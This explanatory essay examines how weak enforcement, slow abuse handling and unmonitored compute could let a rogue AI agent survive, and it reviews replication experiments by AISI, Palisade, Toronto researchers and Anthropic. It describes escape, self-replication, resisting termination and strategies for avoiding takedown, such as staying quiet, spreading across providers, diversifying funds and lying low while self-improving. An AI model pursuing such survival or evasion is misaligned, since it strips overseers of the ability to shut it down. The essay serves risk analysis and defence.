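# How weak enforcement and low attention could help a rogue AI agent survive

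## What a rogue AI agent needs to survive, and who could remove it

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. It can browse the web, write and run code, read email or operate other software. Normally a person or company starts the agent, pays for the computers it runs on and can stop it at will. A rogue AI agent keeps running without the permission of any person responsible for it. Researchers in AI safety have long discussed how such an agent might hold out against people trying to shut it down. Whether anyone would pursue it depends on hosting companies, complaint desks, police forces and the owners of badly secured computers.

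### Rogue agents and misbehaving agents

News coverage uses "rogue" for almost any agent that breaks a rule. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), for example, opens with an agent that had submitted code to a software project. Most such stories are about misbehaving agents, which exceed their instructions but still run on their developer's or user's machines, where somebody can switch them off. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond made a similar distinction after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he considers an AI truly rogue if it has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

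By that standard, the July agents were misbehaving but not rogue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls them rogue, but it also gives the best reason not to, which is that their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stayed on OpenAI's computers, and someone could have shut them down as a last resort. The other incidents that AI companies acknowledged in 2026 seem similar in this respect. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* traces those at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to research or security evaluations.

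Nobody can rule out that a rogue AI agent already exists. The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to show that no copy of its model was running elsewhere, though its author conceded that a copy elsewhere did not seem likely. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, wrote that he would not be terribly surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed, but that he expected them to be short-lived without substantial human support (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, 2026). His view is an informed guess, not based on a count of rogue AIs.

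The word "rogue" has critics too. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in Fortune (2026) that phrases such as "going rogue" make the challenge of control even harder. A technology-law scholar objected, in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, that the phrase creates the impression that agents are beyond the control of the companies that made them. Both criticisms are fair when applied to the headlines, but they apply less to the definition used here, which depends on who permits the program to run and involves no rebellious motive.

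The definition also doesn't specify how the agent came to operate outside human control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms, which are self-replicating agents that people launch deliberately, from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which an agent that pays its own running costs keeps operating after the developer who launched it loses interest or disappears. A worm is not rogue in the sense used here while its maker still directs it, but it becomes rogue if abandoned. Removing an abandoned worm is then much the same job as removing an agent that escaped.

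### What it needs to keep running

Survival takes a model, a machine, a way to pay for them or steal them, and the absence of anyone who removes the agent.

A rogue agent can get a model in two ways. It can run the weights itself, using either its own, copied off the developer's computers, or those of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An open-weight model's developer can't turn off copies that people have already downloaded. Or the agent can pay for access to a model that runs in a company's data centre, as most businesses do.

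An agent that pays a company for access to a model needs little hardware, and a copy of it consists only of code, memory and account keys. But the company can close the account. An agent that runs the model weights independently avoids this risk but is much harder to move. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only when the agent has put model weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software) onto other machines without human supervision. The most capable models would be the most worrying as rogue agents, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that they may also require specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware.

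The agent can rent a machine or hijack one. If it rents, the provider may have to verify its identity under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists identity verification for cloud computing among the steps that models could not yet reliably complete. It adds that researchers had seen AI systems resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. Identity checks don't protect unmonitored compute, which is processors that can run an AI model without any provider checking who uses them or for what.

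Hijacking devices on a large scale creates a botnet, a network that somebody runs without the device owners' knowledge. The owners pay for the electricity and the internet connection, so the network costs its operator very little to maintain. Many of the devices are routers and cameras, which are far too weak to run a capable model but can still relay traffic or store files.

As for money, Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as an inequality:

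$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is expected revenue over some period, say a week. The right side is the cost over the same period of running the model, outside tools, rented servers, payment fees and failed attempts. The paper, dated April 2026, includes a few figures for these amounts. One model's maker reported running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous work. A different agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Together these figures suggest that an agent could roughly break even, but they come from different systems and from people reporting on their own projects. A less favorable result comes from the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which even the leading agents finished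 only around 2.5 percent of jobs to a professional standard. Agents have improved since, but Qu and colleagues know of no comprehensive benchmark that measures an agent's earnings and its costs together.

They also warn that an agent seeking revenue may find illicit work more profitable than honest work. Victims of fraud and spam complain, so earning money this way can increase the agent's risk of removal. An agent running on stolen machines has fewer bills, but the machines' owners may notice it.

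### Who could remove it

Six parties could shut such an agent down, and each controls only part of what it depends on.

| Who | What they can shut off | What lies beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Anything that runs on its own computers | Weights that outsiders have downloaded or copied |
| Model provider (a company selling access to a model) | The account through which the agent uses the model | Agents that run their own weights |
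| Hosting company | The rented machine and the customer's account | Copies at other hosts |
| Internet provider | A subscriber's connection | The machine itself, which keeps running and may reconnect elsewhere |
| Device owner | The hijacked device, by cleaning or unplugging it | Every other device in the network |
| Police | Servers they can seize, and companies they can compel | Machines in countries that do not cooperate |

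The developer and the model provider are often the same company. With an open-weight model they may be strangers to each other.

The number of these parties that must act to remove an agent depends on how independent it is. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. An agent at the first level relies on a human sponsor for accounts and computers, and the sponsor can shut it down by stopping the process. An agent at the second level pays its own costs but still runs on one host, which can disable it however much money it has. An agent at the third level can replicate autonomously, setting up working copies of itself on other machines without human help, so no single party can easily shut down every copy. An agent at the fourth level also revises its own tools and strategies as platforms change their rules. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent has reached the fourth level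 yet, and they list long-term reliability and stable self-modification among the obstacles.

People with the legal or technical power to remove an agent can't use it until they know the agent is there. The detection lag is the time between an agent's first unauthorized act and the moment someone able to stop it learns of it. Even a company that owns the machines can take days to notice. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Hosts and internet providers know less about their customers' programs than OpenAI knew about its own, and they often learn of trouble through abuse reports. These are complaints from outsiders to a hosting company, network or domain registrar (a firm that sells web addresses) that a customer's machine or site is doing harm. The recipient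 may investigate, warn the customer, cut the service off or do nothing.

Governments also depend on outsiders for information about rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four crisis exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a massive cyberattack, and learned only in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They concluded that the government would have limited means to observe the agents and would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks. They wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down, but said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities to carry it out. These are judgments from a two-hour game, not an audit of what agencies have on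 file. But the attack in the game was conspicuous, and officials would have even less to go on if an agent attacked nobody.

### The adversarial assumption

Threat models of rogue AI, including the one the research nonprofit METR published in 2024, commonly assume that capable defenders are actively looking for the agent and trying to remove it. An agent that could survive determined pursuit would clearly be dangerous, so this is a natural starting point. But a safety test built on this assumption could underestimate the danger, because it would class agents that couldn't survive such pursuit as containable, and some of them might run for months if the real pursuers are slow or absent.

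Five conditions could make the world easier for an agent than the assumption supposes. Each is a claim for the evidence to settle.

1. Some hosts and some countries ignore complaints. The extreme case is bulletproof hosting, which its sellers market on the promise that they will ignore or delay complaints and takedown requests.
2. Much of the world's computing power is unmonitored, so an agent could use it without passing an identity check.
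3. Hosts that do respond to abuse reports may take days or weeks over them.
4. No country may have a designated authority for rogue AI agents, meaning a public body with the legal duty and power to lead the response.
5. Defenders have more incidents than time and go after the ones that hurt most. A quiet agent does little visible harm and so gives nobody a strong reason to pursue it.

Unmonitored computers lengthen the detection lag. After detection, permissive hosts and slow complaint desks lower the removal rate, which is the share of running copies that defenders shut down per day. Low priority can both lengthen the lag and lower the removal rate. So can the lack of an authority, because nobody has the job of looking for copies or following up.

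### Surviving, growing and doing harm

Discussions of rogue agents often conflate survival, growth and serious harm. An agent survives if at least one copy keeps running, and it grows if the number of copies rises, but neither guarantees serious harm.

Suppose, hypothetically, that defenders remove 5 percent of copies a day. A single agent that never replicates then has about a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty days. If defenders remove only half a percent a day, its chance is 86 percent. The agent is equally capable in both cases, and its chances improve only because fewer people are removing copies.

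Growth asks for more. Qu and colleagues give the condition as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

where the first term is the rate at which new working copies start and the second the rate at which defenders take them down. At a removal rate of 5 percent a day, each copy must on average start more than one successor every twenty days, and each successor needs its own machine and its own means of support. Even then chance can end the line early. In the standard birth-and-death model from population biology, a lineage that begins with one copy and replicates twice as fast as defenders remove it still dies out half the time. The model also treats removals as independent. Real defenders who learn to recognise one copy may find the rest quickly, and that favours them.

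*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI system replicates reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective and humans may permanently lose control. Shutdowns would be ineffective only if copies start faster than defenders remove them, which is disputed. Permanent loss of control would also require the AI to have power over things people depend on. Achiam expects many rogue AIs within a few years but doubts they would cause a catastrophe, questioning what coercive power they would have. ChatGPT Is Eating the World answers that they could commandeer the software behind banks, power grids and air traffic control. This doesn't show that an agent able to survive on a neglected server could take over those systems. Their operators also have strong reasons to look for intruders, so the assumption that defenders will actively try to find and remove a rogue agent is probably closer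 to the truth there than almost anywhere else.

Weak enforcement therefore helps survival most directly. It helps growth less, because each additional copy could be noticed, and it helps serious harm least, because harm prompts defenders to act. This order could change over time, since an agent might stay quiet for a long while and do its damage late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how a population could become harder to remove in the meantime, as copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently replace those that do not. This requires many copies that differ from one another, so it could not begin with a lone agent that never replicates.

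## The argument that the real world may be easier than threat models assume

### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, describes how AI agents outside anyone's control might multiply. First, a capable model leaves its developer's control because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies itself out. Some of the agents running on it then go rogue, by accident or because someone deliberately releases them. Those agents earn or steal money, spend it on computing power and start more copies. They avoid shutdown long enough to become numerous, and the population eventually does serious damage.

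METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying until they could do the labour of thousands or even millions of people. Money did not look like a barrier, because agents that took 5 percent of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hardware did not look like one either, because many of the processors that can run AI models are outside the large cloud companies.

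This was a desk exercise. Several partial barriers can together stop most agents, even if no single one would. If each of the five steps had a 50 percent chance of happening once the previous one had, all five would happen about 3 percent of the time.

METR also thought that authorities would struggle to shut down agents running on hidden clusters, which are groups of processors whose real users are unknown to the authorities. Running a model takes far fewer machines than training one, so each cluster can be small, and finding one would not necessarily lead investigators to the others. For the same reason, criminal hacking groups and insurgencies have often survived well-funded efforts to eliminate them, but they had people to shelter and supply them, which a rogue agent might not have.

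METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than some other threats. It was more confident that a rogue population could form than that one would do catastrophic harm. Its doubt about the harm is reasonable, because rogue agents would probably have much less computing power than the AI companies, and anyone with bad intentions could use the same models directly.

In a November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still named rogue replication as one of two key threats that could precede an AI takeover. It estimated that by April 2026, in the worst case, OpenAI's models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 and a half hours. METR considered even a 20-hour level too low for rogue replication, and it doubted, for two reasons, that agents would manage it within six months. Agents trying to avoid police and fraud investigators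 would need to do more complex work much more reliably. In addition, agents did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

The period covered by that forecast has now passed. The argument that an agent must be more reliable depends partly on the assumption that someone is working against it, but the agent would have trouble with messy settings even if nobody were looking for it.

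### An escaped model that breaks no law

AI safety researchers have debated online what would happen if somebody found an escaped model. If it were running on a large cloud company's servers, paying its bills and doing nothing obviously illegal, could an outsider call the company and get it switched off?

The pessimists in this debate doubt that a cloud company would readily shut down a rogue agent. Companies take it seriously when a customer stops paying or attacks other customers, but less so when a stranger claims that a paying customer is an escaped AI. Staff would want proof and might be unsure whether they had the right to act. The participants knew of no law that forbids an AI system from existing without an owner. If such agents behaved like small, honest businesses, the public might not care much either.

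Optimists answer that a cloud company can drop a customer who hasn't committed a crime. Hosting an escaped AI would be terrible publicity, and banks and card networks could put pressure on a company that ignored the problem. The model's developer might have a legal claim to stolen weights, and a government that saw a threat to national security would have more forceful options. If the agent turned to fraud or hacking for money, everyone would also have an ordinary reason to remove it.

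The optimists are probably right about a large, reputable company that knows what it is hosting. Their case is weaker for a company with no reputation to protect, and it doesn't apply until someone has identified the agent. Some hosts might even prefer to keep quiet. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a cloud provider realises that a powerful AI is renting its machines. The provider fears that the authorities would confiscate the machines without compensation, so someone there copies the model's weights and sells access to them. The conflict of interest is realistic, because a host that reported the agent would lose a paying customer.

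Qu and colleagues consider the broader objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sustaining agents through central control. They reply that such control can make these agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. They make a similar argument about legal liability, which deters owners whom a court can identify but does little about an agent whose owner has disappeared. This seems right, but making such agents rare would still be a considerable success for defenders, because ten isolated agents are a much smaller problem than ten million.

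Even if companies are willing to act, there may be nobody to coordinate them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of agent copies that outlives the task for which an organisation launched it. The organisation believes that it has switched them off. Their actions can still be attributed to it, but no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the systems where they run.

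### The premises

The case for an easier world comes down to the following steps.

1. A model that can work as an agent for long periods escapes the control of everyone responsible for it. *Empirical:* this depends on how good agents become and how well developers guard them.
2. The agent finds enough computing power, and pays for it or takes it, without anyone establishing who is using it. *Empirical.*
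3. The people able to stop it do not learn of it for a long time. *Empirical.*
4. Those who do learn of it often lack the duty, the legal power or the motive to act, or they remove only some of the copies. *Partly empirical and partly legal.*
5. An agent that faces slow and partial removal needs less skill to persist than one that faces determined pursuit. *Close to a matter of logic, although how much less skill it needs is empirical.*
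6. Some agents that would fail a test built on the adversarial assumption could therefore persist in the real world. *This is the conclusion about survival, and it follows if the earlier steps hold.*
7. Agents that persist may eventually do serious harm. *A forecast, which the conclusion about survival does not establish.*

Evidence about enforcement can't support the argument alone, because an agent that breaks down by itself after three days would fail even if hosts were slow to act. Qu and colleagues explain that long-term reliability is difficult because agents build on their own earlier output, so small mistakes accumulate. They add that it may be enough for an agent to be profitable in one narrow field or from time to time.

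The argument also matters most for agents of moderate ability. A very weak agent would fail even where enforcement is weak, and a very strong one might survive a serious search. There may be a range of ability in between, of unknown width, where an agent would survive only if nobody tried hard to remove it.

### A simple model of growth and removal

A simple arithmetic model shows how slow defenders would have to be. It uses invented numbers for illustration and does not come from a published study.

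Suppose that the number of copies doubles every $D$ days when nobody interferes. The population then grows at a rate of

$$g = \frac{\ln 2}{D}$$

per day, where $\ln 2$ is about 0.693. Suppose also that defenders take an average of $T$ days to notice a copy and act against it. $T$ therefore includes both the detection lag and any delay afterwards. Some actions fail, perhaps because a host closes an account and the copy restarts under another. If a fraction $q$ of actions truly removes a copy, the removal rate is

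$$r = \frac{q}{T}$$

per day. The population grows if $g$ is greater than $r$, which means that it persists if

$$T > \frac{qD}{\ln 2}.$$

If the population doubles every five days when unopposed and all of the defenders' actions work, the limit is 5 divided by 0.693, or 7.2 days. The population would still double about every 18 days if defenders took ten days on average, but would halve about every 11 days if they took five. If only half of their actions work, the limit falls to 3.6 days, so taking five days would no longer be fast enough to shrink the population.

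The limit is just as sensitive to the doubling time. If copies doubled every 50 days, perhaps because large models are expensive to run, fully effective defenders would have 72 days. Experiments have measured doubling times in laboratory conditions, and studies of hosting companies have measured takedown times, but the five days used here was chosen only for convenience.

So far the model assumes that defenders respond at the same speed however many copies there are. That is unlikely. More copies mean more complaints, more stolen machines and more money changing hands, and agents spending millions of dollars would attract the kind of attention that large criminal organisations do. One simple way to represent this is

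$$T = \frac{30}{1 + N/100},$$

where $N$ is the number of copies. A lone copy then lasts about a month before anyone acts, and the delay shrinks as the population grows. The table keeps the five-day doubling time and assumes that every action works.

| Copies running | Days before defenders act | Removal rate per day | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 3.4% | On average, doubles in about 7 days |
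| 100 | 15.0 | 6.7% | Doubles in about 10 days at that rate |
| 316 | 7.2 | 13.9% | Holds steady |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 36.7% | Halves in about 3 days at that rate |

The population settles at about 316 copies. Below that number the defenders are too slow to stop its growth, and above it they remove copies faster than new ones start. The exact figure isn't meaningful because it depends on invented numbers, but the pattern would appear in any version of the model in which defenders react slowly to a few copies and quickly to many. A small population could therefore last a long time in a world where defenders would quickly cut down a large one. A line that began with a single copy would still die out by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

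The model's main weakness is its assumption that defenders remove copies one at a time, when they can often remove many at once. If every copy got in through the same software flaw, one patch could shut them all out. If they all used one account with a model provider, the provider could stop them in a minute by revoking it. The average time to deal with a single copy would then be a poor predictor of how long the population would last.

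A weakness need not wipe out the whole population if only some copies share it. In the model, if defenders removed 90 percent of the 316 copies in one day, the population would recover to half its original size in about three weeks. This assumes that the survivors can keep spreading as before, which they couldn't do if a patch closed the only route they knew.

Early rogue agents may well have weaknesses shared by every copy. Qu and colleagues compare three ways copies could handle money. Each copy might control its own funds, all might share a wallet set up by the developer, or each might keep its own funds and pass some of the surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, because they suit the developer's interests, but only the shared wallet would let one person directly hamper every copy by withdrawing the money. A population whose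 copies differ in their software, suppliers and funding would be harder to remove all at once, but it would also take more skill to build.

A second weakness of the model is that defenders' attention fades as soon as the population shrinks. Real investigators who had dealt with a thousand copies would probably react faster to the next ten, and the remnant that persists in the model could then disappear. But people move on to other emergencies, and a remnant that had stopped causing trouble would be easy to forget.

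### Whether an ignored agent could matter

An agent quiet enough for everyone to ignore may be too small to matter. It has to use little computing power, take little money and upset few people, which limits what it can do. If it expands, it loses the obscurity that protected it. To stay near the frontier, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with a tiny fraction of those companies' resources. People will deliberately deploy millions of other AI systems, some for far more sensitive work than a hidden agent could easily reach. If those systems have dangerous goals, they seem like the larger concern.

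In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries about losing control of AI but concedes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm. He is concerned about a system that is already catastrophically dangerous when it escapes, which could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. He cites a RAND report that explored countermeasures as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and he thinks even these might fail. A neglected agent on a cheap server is not catastrophically dangerous, at least at first.

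In Ånestrand's scenario, rogue AIs first appear in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable open-weight model, and reach about 100,000 by November. Some 70 percent of them try to make money, 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare for states and 7 percent have miscellaneous goals. The other 3 percent are destructive. Most of the effort to remove rogue AIs goes into fighting this group, which is partly why it stays small. Governments can't remove the whole population without closing most data centres, which they consider too costly. By early 2027 there are about a million rogue AIs.

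The scenario gives a coherent account of defenders who concentrate on the worst offenders and leave most of the others running, but it is not data. By early October 2026, nobody had publicly reported anything close to such a population of rogue AIs. The scenario also supports the objection, since its early rogue AIs have few ways to improve and stay well behind the systems inside AI companies. In a companion post, *what if agent 4 breaks out*, the early rogue AIs are too weak to be a major concern.

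The simplest of the three replies to the objection is that the agent can wait. An agent that is harmless this year may have access to better open-weight models next year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Lower computing requirements would let more people train capable models, and an agent could switch to one of these without having to develop it. But the people looking for intruders would have better models too, so waiting would help most against targets that never improve their defences.

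Waiting is also risky. A lone agent with a 0.5 percent chance of being removed each day has only about a 16 percent chance of surviving a year. At 5 percent a day, it has almost no chance. An agent that plans to wait for years therefore needs either to be almost completely ignored or to have enough copies to replace those it loses, and making copies is the activity most likely to get it noticed.

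Another reply is that the agent can improve itself while it hides. The companion post considers this for Agent-4, a fictional system at the leading AI company that is far more capable than the early rogue AIs. Its author expects that Agent-4 would lie low after escaping, to avoid provoking measures such as a worldwide shutdown of AI processors, and would work on a successor while it hid. This is a reasonable strategy for an agent that can already do advanced AI research. It is much less convincing for a weak agent on a few neglected machines, which is the kind most likely to benefit from being ignored but lacks the skill and computing power to build a successor.

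The third reply seems stronger to me as an argument about numbers than about any single agent.

Different people may release other rogue agents for different reasons, and each agent may be too minor for anyone to pursue. Defenders respond faster as a population grows only if they recognise it as one problem. A hundred unrelated groups of thirty copies might be reported to different companies in different countries as separate small nuisances, even though together they would be ten times the size of the steady population in the model above. The groups would also be unlikely to share one account or one flaw, so no single action would probably remove them all.

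Qu and colleagues also argue that rare agents need not be insignificant, citing early malware, botnets and blockchain systems, which looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. The comparison is suggestive but selective, since most marginal software stays marginal. People also kept improving those systems because they profited from them or believed in them. A rogue agent might attract such people, but then its growth would depend as much on them as on slow enforcement.

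The importance of a lingering population may also depend on whether other AI development continues. While AI companies are advancing quickly, rogue agents with little computing power will probably fall further behind. If governments paused that work, agents outside their control could continue it and might narrow the gap. Barnett, whose paper is about keeping such a pause possible, classes the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. Sceptics reply that governments able to enforce a worldwide pause could also cut off most of rogue agents' computing power. That would limit the agents' growth, but finding the last few copies could still be harder than stopping companies, which have known addresses and employees.

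## What replication experiments leave out about defenders

The faster an agent can make working copies of itself, the faster defenders must act. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how quickly agents can do this, and the agents' success rates have risen sharply. However, the researchers built the test networks themselves, using vulnerable machines, and it seems that nobody tried to stop the agents while they worked.

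### Renting machines and holding on to them

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a benchmark of the skills an AI would need to replicate autonomously. It sorts these skills into four groups: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and persistence, which means keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control for a long time. AISI wrote 20 families of tasks and ran them in a sealed-off test environment with simulated versions of outside services, such as payment processors and cloud companies.

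The models did best at getting hold of computers. They could navigate a cloud company's website, rent a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at a simple simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. In their paper on the benchmark, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

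The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached AISI's threshold on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. The threshold was a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time would reach it, because

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52.$$

Giving a model ten attempts is a fair way to test whether it has a skill at all. Outside a laboratory, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm or prompt an abuse report, and the agent may not get to try again.

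AISI's later figures are much higher. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* quotes AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, in which success on replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI had still seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. It had expected identity checks to become easier for models as image generators improved, but in February 2026 the International AI Safety Report still listed identity checks among the steps that models could not complete reliably.

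According to AISI, a model that can't do all of the tasks in its benchmark probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together. In some tasks, AISI protected the weights with security measures of varying strength, and the models struggled against the more realistic ones. But its example of a persistence task is to build a control system for a network of machines to a fixed specification, which tests whether an agent can set up a foothold but not whether it could keep one while somebody tried to take it away.

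*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would replicate without being told to. The study put 21 models in charge of services on a cluster of computers and gave them problems such as a surge in demand or a threat of termination. More than half showed a pronounced tendency to replicate out of control. In the surge test, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both copied themselves in all ten trials, but only Qwen made more copies than the job needed, which it did every time. The copies ran on a cluster that the researchers had given the agent access to, so an administrator could have deleted them all. The study therefore measures how readily models replicate and has little bearing on whether their copies would survive.

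### Copying onto a machine with a planted flaw

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an AI agent could complete the whole sequence of breaking into a server, copying an AI model and its supporting software onto it, and getting the copy to answer questions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it agreed to try (81 percent), and refused in four others.

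Palisade had Claude install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, rather than copy itself, because outsiders don't have Claude's weights. Some of the Qwen models did copy themselves, though less reliably. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs.

In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and raised the rate of working copies from 6 percent to 81 percent. All of that improvement came from copying and installing the model. The server was so easy to break into that the test could not measure any difference in how well the two models could break in, and a harder server might have lowered both success rates by any amount.

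Each of Palisade's servers had one deliberate, easy-to-exploit flaw and none of the defensive layers of a real deployment, such as intrusion detection. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. The researchers think that finding reachable, vulnerable and sufficiently powerful servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly". He adds that an agent sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous.

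Palisade's researchers answer that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. They add that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on one rented machine and copied itself onto three more in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

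Comparing an hour with ten days makes the defenders' position look hopeless because it sets the agent's best case against their ordinary one. The one-hour figure is for a case where a suitable machine with a known address is already available. The ten-day figure comes from intrusions in general, which need not involve anything as conspicuous as moving 119 gigabytes of model weights. O'Reilly is probably right about a company that monitors its network even moderately well, but his argument is weaker for a server whose owner seldom looks at it.

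The later steps in Palisade's experiment were also much less reliable than the first. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, success fell from 19 percent on the first server to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. An agent that succeeds 9 percent of the time needs about 11 attempts, on average, to leave one successor. In the laboratory, failed attempts had no consequences, and the researchers could run as many as they wanted.

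Some outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about rogue agents than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. The two dangers overlap because a criminal could supply what the agents lack, including a list of targets and an account that has passed an identity check, and could then lose control of the agents.

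### A week on a vulnerable network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of the tests. In each of 15 trials, a team led by the University of Toronto released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 servers, Windows computers and smart devices, and let it run for seven days without human help. The worm used an open-weight model to work out a new approach for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and can be stopped by patching the flaws it exploits.

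The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine that had one, it installed another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their prompts to the copies of the model on these machines. The worm didn't need an account with an AI company, so no such company could have cut it off.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 percent, and copied itself to 20.4 of them. In some runs it reached a seventh generation. The paper gives the share of the network as 73.8 percent, but that figure seems to be the share of the vulnerabilities the worm had found. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

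The worm grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, so it doubled roughly every 1.6 days. In the simple model of growth and removal, defenders whose actions always worked would have to remove each copy within about 2.3 days, on average, to stop the population growing. But the researchers had deliberately planted common vulnerabilities across the network. On a network where most machines were up to date, the worm would spread more slowly and defenders would have longer.

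Guan and colleagues gave the worm no way to hide, to avoid helping criminals. It didn't cover its tracks or limit its use of the network. This would be a serious handicap against a security team, but it wouldn't matter if nobody was looking for the worm. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a commentary from a consultancy, notes that only a little over half of the worm's attempts to exploit flaws succeeded. It adds that modern security controls could have detected the failures, which implies that the test network lacked such controls.

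*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists ordinary measures that would still break the worm's path: dividing a network into separate sections, patching, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines. An organisation can do the first two long before any worm arrives, but it can do the others only after somebody has noticed that something is wrong.

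### Television boxes instead of data centres

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm needed at least some machines with powerful processors. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", a paper on whether an agent could survive on cheap household devices instead. Nobody checks who is running what on a television box, so such devices are among the least monitored sources of computing power.

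Anthropic tested running a model and spreading one in separate experiments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. To test running a model, the researchers split one of Google's small models, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware.

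For the second test, the researchers simulated eight Android devices on Google's cloud and left them open to intrusion. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. It was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each device it reached. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence.

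A very large model could manage the spreading and small models could run on cheap hardware, but no model did both. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic itself stressed this limit. The company also said that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. That may be true of a future design, but in the experiment, switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread.

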